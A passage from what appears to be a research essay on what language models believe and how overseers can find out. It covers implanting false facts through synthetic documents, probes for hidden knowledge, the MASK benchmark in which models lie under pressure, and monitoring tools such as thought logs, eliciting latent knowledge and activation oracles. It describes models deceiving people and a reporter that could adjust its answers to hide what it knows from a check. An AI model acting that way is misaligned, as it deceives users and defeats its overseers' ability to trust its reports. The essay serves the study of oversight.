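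This is better evidence of dispositional belief than a correct answer to a direct question, because it also covers inference and action. The result is especially impressive for document training, since writing code for an oven is very different from predicting the next word of a fake textbook. The variety of documents seems to have been important. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on these indirect ones.

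However, the scores leave out some failures to act. The researchers told the judge to mark a response as ambiguous if it didn't clearly reflect either version, and they discarded ambiguous responses. In the practical tasks, the score therefore measures which version a model relies on when it relies on one, so a model that often ignored the subject could still score highly. In our library example, this would mean leaving out every recommendation in which the flaw made no visible difference.

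The scores for recent events also need careful interpretation because several of these falsehoods deny that something surprising happened. A model with no information about the events would often agree with such denials anyway, and the unmodified model already did.

### Telling the model to doubt itself

The next tests challenged the implanted fact. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text that assumed the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

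Prompted models often abandoned the false claim when challenged. When told to doubt what it had been taught, a model with a prompt about the Kansas vote correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment. When asked to criticise a text about the vote, it added that 59% had voted against. The document-trained model kept saying that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and in debates such models often tried to persuade their opponent. Document-trained models were much less consistent in defending egregiously false claims.

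Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts, then let it write up to 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions. The extra reasoning made almost no difference to its answers. The model switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of cases. Sometimes it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. So these beliefs, unlike the answer to a multiplication problem, didn't depend much on how long the model could reason, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

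Evidence weakened the false belief more than argument did. Document-trained models gave up much of their false belief when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A model without this training was about as easy to mislead with a search result that supported the falsehood. Since both relied on search results, the change is not good evidence that the trained belief was shallow.

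### Two kinds of probe, two answers

To test whether the model internally represented an implanted falsehood as true, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one giving the implanted falsehood and the other the truth it replaced. They counted a success only if the probe labelled the falsehood true and the truth false.

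Prompting worked as well as document training on most facts by this measure, and both failed only on the most egregious ones. If this were the only internal test, we would conclude that a prompted model represents the false fact as true, even though it stops affirming the fact when told to think for itself.

The researchers therefore tried a harder test, looking for any single direction in the activations that would separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and left 20 other subjects untouched. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

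These adversarial probes detected most of the falsehoods. They missed only falsehoods from document training: all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks and inferences | Mostly used the false fact | Mostly did not | Mostly used it |
| Instructions to doubt, and debate | Often gave it up | Did poorly | Mostly kept it, except for egregious facts |
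| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly read it as true | Did poorly | Mostly read it as true |
| Adversarial probe | Told it apart from truths | Told it apart from truths | Missed the most plausible facts |

Slocum and colleagues caution that an adversarial probe may not detect disbelief. They found that one such probe relied on features for false statements, as expected, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A model could therefore represent "Roman concrete absorbs methane" as an unusual claim and still believe it, just as most people find it unusual that octopuses have three hearts but believe it.

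Document training also affected activations when the implanted fact was irrelevant. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after training, and found that the average difference between the two sets of activations pointed to words about the implanted fact. When they added more of this difference to the activations, the model wrote text that resembled the training documents. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training reduced the effect. A model trained on documents about the Kansas vote may therefore have activations related to the vote while it reads about gardening. That meets at most the content condition for occurrent belief, since the model needn't be judging anything about Kansas or using that content to predict the next word.

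### Acting on a claim and then disowning it

The prompted models are a hard case for both standards because they used the false fact in their work and then abandoned it when told to doubt it.

On the dispositional standard, a model that abandons a claim when challenged may still have believed it. A baker who read in a staff handbook that cakes bake at 450°F should reconsider when told the handbook contains mistakes, but she may still have believed it before then. The prompted model's new answer is more revealing, because the model gave the true Kansas result and even the margin without receiving any new information about them. It already had this information in its weights and had been deferring to the prompt.

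Another experiment suggests that this deference is close to pretending. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It showed the same pattern, doing well on ordinary questions and poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations where a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle falsehoods and events before the end of the training data, the pretending model used the false fact much less often than the document-trained model did. We would expect this if the pretending model had only accepted the claim in Bratman's sense, since people stop relying on what they merely accept when the stakes change.

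So a dispositionalist can say that the prompted model doesn't believe the false fact, or that the belief belongs only to a role that the prompt sets up. The model does have a disposition to use the fact, which predicts the code for the oven quite well, but this disposition is part of a wider pattern that also includes a readiness to state the truth when the model has permission or a good reason to.

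Someone who looks for occurrent belief would describe the same model differently. While the model writes code for an oven that heats to 450°F, some internal pattern probably encodes that temperature and contributes to the output. Whether the model also accepts the claim depends on which probe we trust, because the ordinary probe labels the claim true and the adversarial probe distinguishes it from known truths. When the researchers reran the ordinary probe with the instruction to doubt, its readings fell much more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones, so the internal state changed along with the answer. By the occurrent standard, the model may simply have made different judgments in the two conversations.

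In the same experiments, the researchers added a warning to each synthetic document that its purpose was to make a language model believe something false. The warning barely weakened the resulting belief, except on egregious facts. But when they trained the model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend, it stopped expressing the false belief once the prompt was removed. They suggest that this training changed only how the model plays a role.

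### Two laws of gravity

The second hard case involves a model that learned a false law from documents. According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The documents claimed that Newton had discovered an inverse-cube law of gravity, with $r^3$ in place of $r^2$. Doubling the distance between two planets reduces the force between them to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one.

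After training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. Its false beliefs about gravity also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. They give this as an example of a model that seems to believe something in one setting and not in another.

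It seems likely that the weights still held the true law, which appears throughout ordinary physics texts, and that the request for criticism brought it out. The request may also have hinted at the answer. In the published examples for the Kansas vote, the prompt says that the text came from a model with some false beliefs and asks what exactly is false. A model that treated both laws as fairly plausible might pick the inverse-cube law because something in the text had to be wrong. But the hint can't be the whole explanation, because similar requests usually failed to make document-trained models find the error when the falsehood was less blatant.

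Unlike the baker who changes her mind about the handbook, the model has the same weights in both tests and would presumably go back to the inverse-cube law if given another physics problem in a new chat. It also has no obvious reason to hide what it believes. On the dispositional standard, this is a clear case of in-between belief. An access table describes it better than a yes or no, with the inverse-cube law in the row for solving problems and the inverse-square law in the row for criticising texts.

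The conflict is less of a problem under the occurrent standard, because a model can judge differently in different passes. But applying that standard requires evidence about those passes. The test with physics problems records only what the model wrote, so it can't show whether the model represented the inverse-cube law as true or had merely learned to write the formula with a 3 in it. A researcher could check by changing the representation of the exponent partway through a problem and seeing whether both the calculation and its explanation change.

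A representationalist might say that the model stores both laws and that different questions retrieve different ones. On that view, the model has contradictory beliefs. Brie Gertler says the same about Juliet, the professor with biased reactions. But a model can store a claim without believing it, so we would need to know what makes the second law a belief. The obvious answer is that the model uses it to find mistakes, which is a fact about the model's dispositions.

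The difference would matter to an engineer who tested the model by asking it to find errors in physics texts, because the model would pass and then get orbit calculations wrong.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

In the gravity case, some question elicited each law. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts that a model may encode but almost never produce. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which record label an artist belonged to.

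For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had never come up. They then scored every candidate answer and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

This definition has the advantage of applying to any scoring method. The external methods used only the model's output probabilities, either of generating the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The internal method was a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external method.

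The probe did better than the external methods for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

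They illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes it, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
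| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When answering freely, Gemma usually generated "BMW". When asked to check each answer, it labeled "Volvo Buses" true, but it also labeled "BMW Group" true. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above the others.

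By the dispositional standard, Gemma doesn't believe that Volvo Buses makes the B58, because it affirms this when somebody suggests it but also affirms the contrary when somebody suggests that. It has at most a disposition to recognise the answer, like a person who has a name on the tip of her tongue. The case for saying that she has a belief is stronger, because she would usually reject the wrong names.

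The probe ranked the right answer, "Volvo Buses", first but gave it a score of only 0.465, so it would narrowly classify the answer as false. The answer ranked first only because the others scored even lower. A perfect value of $K$ therefore doesn't show that Gemma occurrently believes the right answer while reading it, and its significance also depends on how many wrong answers the right one is ranked against.

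As in other probe tests, the researchers had to supply the correct answer first. The result shows that Gemma's weights hold information that can help sort candidate answers, but not that the correct answer was active while Gemma was writing "BMW".

This limits the practical value of hidden knowledge. Models answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average when they generated the most probable token at each step. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already having the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they didn't check whether the models knew related facts.

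Their results and the implanted-fact experiments seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a probe is more reliable than the model's answers. For obscure facts, the probe is a better guide to the truth than anything the model says, but when a prompt supplies a falsehood, an ordinary probe classifies it as true, and the model's answers under scrutiny are a better guide. Both results are consistent if a probe measures how the model assesses a sentence in its current context. That assessment can draw on information the model fails to express, and a misleading prompt can also make it wrong.

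### When pressure produces a lie

The models in the gravity and Volvo cases had no apparent motive for giving a wrong answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies models that do have one. To separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that says something false may simply be mistaken, the researchers first establish what the model believes by asking neutral questions and checking that its answers are consistent. Then they put it in a situation that encourages it to say otherwise. They count the model as dishonest if what it says under pressure contradicts its earlier answer, whether or not that answer was true.

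Suppose a model states in several neutral chats that a library has a security flaw. A system prompt then instructs it to work for the company that sells the library and to protect sales, and a customer asks whether the library is safe. If the model answers yes, it contradicts its stated belief, whereas the same answer would be a mistake if it had sincerely believed that the library was safe.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the leading models at the time scored well on existing tests of truthfulness, but they often lied under pressure. These models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

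*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having over 1,500 examples in six categories. One category tests whether a model maintains a falsehood it has already told, and another asks it to make up statistics. Some categories are clearer cases of lying than others. If a user asks a model to continue a half-finished draft full of false claims, the model may write statements that contradict its answers to neutral prompts without asserting them, as a novelist does.

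The benchmark relies on a dispositional view of belief, but it gives more weight to answers to neutral questions than to answers given under pressure. This is reasonable if the pressure gives the model a reason to hide what it thinks, because a motive to lie is one of Schwitzgebel's excusing conditions. Slocum and colleagues did almost the reverse, giving more weight to what a model said when told to doubt itself than to what it said in ordinary conversation. Both approaches can be right, because encouragement to deceive gives a believer a reason to say something other than what she thinks, while encouragement to check gives her a reason to say what she really thinks.

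The approaches conflict more directly over facts that appear only in a prompt. In one category of the MASK benchmark, the system prompt gives the model some private facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story. The researchers ask no neutral questions because the facts are already in the context, so they in effect treat the model as believing them. But Slocum and colleagues found that a model may use facts from a prompt without really believing them.

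I think the difference lies in what the model already has in its weights. A model told that a meeting has moved to Tuesday has no other answer to go back to, but a model told that cakes bake at 450°F has learned otherwise from thousands of recipes. We could test this by telling a model to doubt each prompt. If it still planned for Tuesday but went back to 350°F, it would be reasonable to credit it with the first belief but not the second.

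Comparing answers can't show which representation is active when the model lies. The model might represent the library as flawed throughout and decide to deny it, which would be an ordinary lie. Or the system prompt might lead it to represent the library as safe, which would be closer to the case of the prompted models whose judgment changed with their context. Ren and colleagues report that simple interventions on internal representations made models more honest, so something in the activations affects whether pressure makes a model lie. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would also have to determine from the activations whether the model represents the library as flawed while it writes the denial, and the probes of Ying and colleagues did badly on this kind of flattery and deceit.

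### From what a model says to what it chooses

The MASK benchmark compares one statement with another, so a model could pass without acting on anything it says. The implanted-fact experiments come closer to testing action, because a model that writes a recipe or code has to use a fact rather than just state it. But these experiments only test whether the model uses the false version of a fact or the true one, not how confident it is. A more precise test would compare the probability a model states with the choices it makes.

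Suppose a model says that there is a 30% chance that a library is flawed. Replacing the library would take $s$ hours of work, and a break-in through the flaw would cost $L$ hours. If $p$ is the chance of such a break-in, a model that only wants to save time should replace the library when

$$pL > s$$

If we assume for simplicity that any flaw leads to a break-in and that a break-in causes 40 hours of work, a model whose choices match its stated probability of 30% should accept up to 12 hours of work to replace the library. If, as we vary the number of hours $s$ that replacement takes, the model replaces the library only when $s$ is below 4, its choices fit a probability of 10%, because 4/40 = 0.1.

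This gap could mean that the stated 30% doesn't guide the model's choices. It could also mean that the model gives less weight to the break-in than we assumed, since a 30% chance of losing about 13 hours would justify the same choices. We could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same decision with the 30% chance of a flaw stated in the prompt. If it now accepts up to 12 hours of work, it weighs the outcomes as we assumed, and its earlier choices were not based on the probability it gave.

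The researcher should ask for the probability and the choice in separate conversations. Otherwise the stated probability is in the context when the model chooses, and the model may calculate its choice from it. That would show that the model can act on a probability it has just written down, but not that it would have used the same probability if nobody had asked for one.

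## What an overseer must extract under each standard

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its choices tells an overseer how the model behaves, but she may want to know something else. In the library example, where the model has recommended the library without mentioning its flaw, she might want to:

1. explain the recommendation, for example by finding out whether the model picked the library because of the flaw
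2. predict what the model will do in new conditions, such as when a hospital asks for similar code
3. obtain a warning that the model could have given but didn't.

To explain the recommendation, she needs to know what was active while the model wrote it and whether that made a difference. If the flaw was inactive, the explanation is duller, but she still has to apply the occurrent standard to reach it. A model that would affirm the flaw when asked could have written the same words in either state. (The exception, as before, is explaining why two models differ, which depends on their weights.)

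To predict what the model will do for the hospital, the overseer needs the dispositional standard. The hospital's prompt will produce its own activations, so knowing that the flaw was active last time would help only if she also knew what tends to activate it, which is a fact about the model's dispositions. She would do better to test the model on many prompts like the hospital's.

The developer who is about to install the library needs the warning whether the model was actively representing the flaw, had information about it stored unused in its weights, or would have needed 800 tokens of reasoning to discover it. The dispositional standard is closer than the occurrent one to what the overseer needs, but it is still too narrow, because a model that is only disposed to form the belief will also produce the warning if she gives it time to reason. She can decide how much computation to allow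 without settling how much a belief may require. If she wants to accuse the model of keeping quiet, though, she again has to explain what it did.

### Asking afterwards

An overseer can ask the model whether it was taking the flaw into account, but the question starts new forward passes. Asking "Did you know about the flaw when you recommended this library?" also puts the words "the flaw" in the context, so the model may well recall the security notice even if it didn't before. An accurate account of the flaw shows that the information is in the weights, but not that it was active when the model made the recommendation. Attention could in principle retrieve a trace of the earlier state from the key-value cache, but we would need evidence that the answer came from such a trace rather than a guess about what a model in that position would have known.

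If the overseer has the weights and the full text, including any hidden reasoning, she can rebuild almost the same activations a month later, just as a service does when it moves a conversation to another server. Someone who can only send the model messages through a company's website can't do this and has to rely on asking the model.

### A thousand recommendations

Some invented numbers show how much the two methods' results can differ. Suppose a model recommends the flawed library in 1,000 slightly different conversations. In 960 of them, it would affirm the flaw if asked. In 50 of those 960, the flaw is active while the model writes. The overseer's detector, which reads activations, catches 90% of the cases where the flaw is active and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

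The detector therefore raises 0.9 × 50 = 45 true alarms and 0.02 × 950 = 19 false ones.

| | Questioning | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations flagged | 960 | 64 |
| Flagged, with the flaw active | 50 | 45 |
| Share of flags with the flaw active | 5% | 70% |
| Active cases missed | 0 | 5 |

Questioning finds all 50 active cases but doesn't distinguish them from the rest of the 960. If the overseer checked the 960 at random, she would find an active one about once in every nineteen checks.

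More generally, if the flaw is active in a share $\pi$ of cases, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those with a false-alarm rate of $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here the share of alarms that are correct is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.019), or about 0.70. This share depends heavily on how rare the active cases are. If the flaw were active in only 5 recommendations, the same detector would raise four or five true alarms and about 20 false ones, so only 18% would be correct.

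The detector is much worse than questioning for warning developers, because it produces 64 warnings and questioning produces 960. Even the detector's 19 false alarms are useful, since the library is flawed every time and the alarms are wrong only about what was active in the model.

For prediction, 960 out of 1,000 gives a rate of 96%, accurate to about one percentage point, but only for this question in conversations like these. The rate could still be 20% when a user insists that the library is fine.

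The detector also leaves the explanation incomplete, because in some of the 45 cases it correctly flags, the flaw may have been active without affecting the recommendation. Only an intervention on the activations could show whether it had an effect.

With either method, she also has to think of the flaw first, because a specific question or a detector covers only one proposition. A vaguer question, such as whether there is anything she should know about the library, may bring out things she hadn't thought of, but a detector is harder to broaden.

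### Thought logging

Chalmers's proposal for thought logging is meant to be open-ended in this way. A second system would take the computational facts about a model and output a running list of its propositional attitudes. In his simplest example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He would like fuller logs to link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. With such a log, the overseer could look for "the library is flawed" and check whether it was linked to the recommendation.

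Nobody can build such a log yet, and Chalmers describes how existing methods fall short. Ordinary probes need separate training for each proposition. Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that matches names to countries. Together the probes can output "Greg lives in Italy", but the method works only for propositions of a few set forms. Sparse autoencoders are networks that represent each activation vector using a few units from a very large set, and they don't need a list of propositions in advance. In one that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, around 100 of 34 million units were active at a time, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable. But most meaningful units represent concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. A written chain of thought consists of propositions, but it can misdescribe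 the computation behind it or leave out important parts.

Restricting the log to active attitudes avoids the endless entries of the form *p*-or-*q*. A network that is judging that the library is flawed can't have a separate active pattern for every sentence like "the library is flawed or the moon is a balloon", because a forward pass computes a limited set of numbers, each to limited precision. At 100 active units per token, a 300-token answer would produce 30,000 entries.

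This works only if each entry in the log matches a pattern that functions as that proposition within the network. Whatever carries the information that *p* also carries the information that *p*-or-*q*, so a log of everything an observer could infer from the activations would again be infinite.

In the example of the thousand recommendations, a perfect log of this kind would record the flaw for 50 recommendations but not for the other 910 in which the model would have affirmed it if asked. An overseer who relied on the log could explain each recommendation, but she would miss most of the available warnings and have little basis for predicting what the model would say to the hospital. A searchable log might cover inactive beliefs too, but the overseer would again need to know what to search for.

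### Whether there is a single list to log

Even for active attitudes, there may be no one correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, bases this objection on the work of Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson. Davidson asked how we could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from behavior alone, if we assume the stranger is fairly rational. Several incompatible answers might fit all the evidence equally well. If the same is true of an AI agent, a thought logger's output will partly reflect its designer's choices. The abstract concludes that we should either reject the idea that the best interpretation determines what an agent's attitudes are, or find and defend stricter constraints on interpretation.

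This is a more serious problem for interpreters who can observe only behavior. Chalmers prefers David Lewis's version of Davidson's project, in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about a person, including what is in their head. He accepts that theories that define a state's content by how a system uses it often leave that content indeterminate. Many theorists therefore also appeal to information, meaning what the state correlates with. If a pattern appears whenever a library has a published security notice, and it makes the model warn people, we can rule out many interpretations of that pattern.

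But we can't easily rule out all of them. The pattern might mean "this library is flawed" or "this library has a published notice". The overseer can usually ignore the difference, because both readings lead to the same predictions about libraries with notices. Their predictions differ when the model has found an unpublished flaw itself, so she could use such a case as a test. If two readings led to the same predictions in every possible case, it would make no practical difference which one she picked.

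### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano suggests a definition that doesn't require the right interpretation. It concerns when a question-answering system is better informed than some other computation. The system might be a person judging a debate between AI systems, or a large team of people who split a question into parts. Roughly, the system is ascription universal if it knows everything useful that we could sensibly say any given computation "believes".

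The definition treats the two sides differently. It counts the overseer's answers to questions as the overseer's beliefs. This would misidentify the beliefs of a liar, or of a Spanish speaker questioned in English, but it suits people who intend to rely on the overseer's answers.

Christiano allows many procedures for ascribing beliefs to a computation. We can treat its outputs as answers. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play is good for Black. We can also look at what an output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number hadn't been prime, we might say the program knows that the number is prime. When a system gives different answers in Spanish and English, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. Christiano doesn't think there is a unique answer even to what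 a human "really" believes.

The procedure has to be reasonable, though, which mainly means that it must not work out the answer itself. Suppose a procedure takes the name of the recommended library, looks up its security notices, and ascribes their contents to the model as beliefs. Because the procedure finds the flaw in the notices, it would ascribe a true belief about the flaw even to a model that had no information about the library.

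The last step is to say what "better informed" means. Christiano represents a set of beliefs by the expected value it assigns to each quantity. We can't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually revise a few estimates in the wrong direction. So he judges the two sets of beliefs from a third point of view, which we can take to be our own. Call our expectations $\mathbb{E}$, the overseer's $\mathbb{E}_1$ and the computation's $\mathbb{E}_2$. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

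$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\,\big]$$

If the overseer dominates the model, our estimate of $X$ should equal the estimate we expect the overseer to have, whatever we learn about the probabilities that either one assigns. For example, let $X$ be 1 if the library is flawed and 0 if it isn't, and suppose we learn that the overseer gives the flaw a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.99. If the overseer dominates, our estimate should be 0.1. If we instead say 0.5, because the model's confidence makes us suspect that it has picked up something the overseer missed, then the overseer doesn't dominate.

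No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, since some computations will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation, ideally so that it is only slightly more powerful than the computation. In practical versions, the overseer can also inspect the computation, for instance through a neural network's weights and activations. He doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would be universal without further ideas.

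We can use this definition without choosing between the occurrent and dispositional standards. One procedure for ascribing beliefs might count only what is active in a forward pass, and another might count whatever the model would affirm and act on. If both are reasonable, the overseer has to do as well as either. Indeterminacy of content also matters less, because the overseer has to do as well as every reasonable interpretation.

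However, an overseer could be well informed about the library without being well informed about the model. It could know about the flaw in all 1,000 cases without knowing in which 50 it was active. It could give each case a probability of 5% and still meet the definition, as long as neither we nor the model had better information. Universality would therefore ensure that the overseer could give the warnings, but not necessarily that it could explain the recommendations.

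People who disagree about whether unused abilities count as beliefs will also disagree about which procedures are reasonable. Christiano calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition. Suppose the model could find the flaw only by writing 800 tokens about the library's components, and a procedure lets it write those tokens and then ascribes the conclusion to the original recommendation. If the computation is the run that produced the recommendation, the procedure seems to be doing the hard work, because the reasoning happens only when somebody applies the procedure. If the computation is the model together with its ability to reason, the model does the hard work.

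Christiano himself raises the difficult case of a program that makes predictions by simulating a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. We could ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this program, but only after working out which atoms make up Alice. To match those beliefs, the overseer would have to find hypotheses that connect facts about atoms to facts about people.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

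In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same gap between a model's terms and ours. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would also look good if the actions tampered with the camera or let a thief swap the diamond for a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way take the tampering into account. The problem is to train a "reporter", an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal computation, to reveal the tampering to people.

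An obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people find easy to judge and hope that it also answers the hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the room into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage. If people mislabel a few training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

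Christiano and colleagues give informal signs that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they don't formally define what the model "knows". The first signs are that the question is about something in the world, such as where the diamond is, that the model understands the words, and that the fact matters to what training rewards. The last is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact and improves the model's performance because of that correlation, including on the input in question. They don't claim that knowledge requires all of this, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. They think this is good enough for now, because every method they consider fails in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew.

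These criteria fall between our two standards. They require something in the model's computation on a particular input to affect the output, which is close to occurrent belief. But their signs also include a robust correlation and the fact that the model would answer correctly in cases people can judge for themselves, and both of these are facts about many inputs. The criteria are meant to identify models that give a wrong answer despite knowing better, so they can't require the model to affirm the truth in every case.

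The criteria also fit the vault case better than the library case. The predictor must account for the tampering every time to predict the footage correctly. A model can recommend a library fluently while information about the flaw stays in its weights, without that information improving the recommendation. At most the 50 active cases would clearly meet the criteria, although the model could have given a warning in 960.

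Since one answer can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing answers across many cases. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one part of a computer's memory, leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. Independently, the vault really stops the thief 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half of all cases.

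| Average probability reported | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator starts from people's expectation that tampering and a successful defence are equally rare. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it treats the two as equally likely explanations. It almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the footage. This produces a strong negative correlation between two unrelated events, which a researcher could penalize during training. Christiano and colleagues also describe how a bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation, so the check doesn't solve the problem. But the check does provide evidence that a single reading of the activations could not, because it uses the reporter's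 dispositions across many cases to assess whether its answers come from the predictor's internal state.

For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This should catch more problems, but it also produces more false alarms. If the overseer of the library had ten detectors, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, at least one would go off in $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of the inactive cases, which gives 174 false alarms. Even if the ten detectors together caught all 50 active cases, the flaw would be active in only 22% of the flagged recommendations.

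### Translating activations into words

Researchers have begun to train something like these reporters for language models. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It can answer in sentences, which is closer to what a thought log requires than the ranked list of single words given by the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues.

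*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers trained them on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Training the Llama oracle took only 90 hours on one kind of specialized chip. They used each oracle on the model it was trained with or on further-trained versions of that model. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe combines conversations about activations, classification tasks with two possible answers, and practice at predicting the text just before or after the passage the activations came from.

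Some researchers ask an oracle directly what a model believes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they gave an oracle another model's activations and asked whether that model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the options in both orders, in case the oracle tended to pick the last one. In one version, the oracle had to answer with one of the two words, so it couldn't answer that the model wasn't representing its situation at all. However, the researchers also compared the two words' scores, and a very small gap might be a sign of this.

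*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a larger setup in which the oracle receives activations from every layer of the model for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript, then answers an oversight question about that transcript. An overseer could use such a tool to ask about the library's flaw without training a new probe, and her question would never appear in the conversation she was checking.

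The answers are often unusable, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models were tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's stated confidence may not help to sort good answers from bad ones. Earlier work found that a language model's written confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct, and the study found the same problem in some oracles. Sampling several answers to a question and keeping an answer only when the samples mostly agree reduces the number of made-up answers.

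The overseer needs both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and the figure of one half is neither. To illustrate its possible effect, suppose half of an oracle's readings were too vague to use and the rest were as accurate as our invented detector. The oracle would raise 22 or 23 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones. About 70% of its alarms would still be correct, but it would miss more than half of the active cases.

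An oracle can also miss a proposition that the activations clearly represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. So if an oracle doesn't mention the flaw, that is weak evidence that the flaw was inactive.

The opposite mistake matters more for the choice between the two standards. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. This resembles the human simulator, which answers from what anyone could see. In the library example, an oracle could work out from the activations that the model was recommending a certain library. Because the oracle is a retrained copy of the same model, it probably also has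 information about the flaw in its weights. It could then report the flaw even if that information had not been active in the original model. The overseer would think she had read an occurrent belief, when she had learned about a disposition by questioning a copy of the model.

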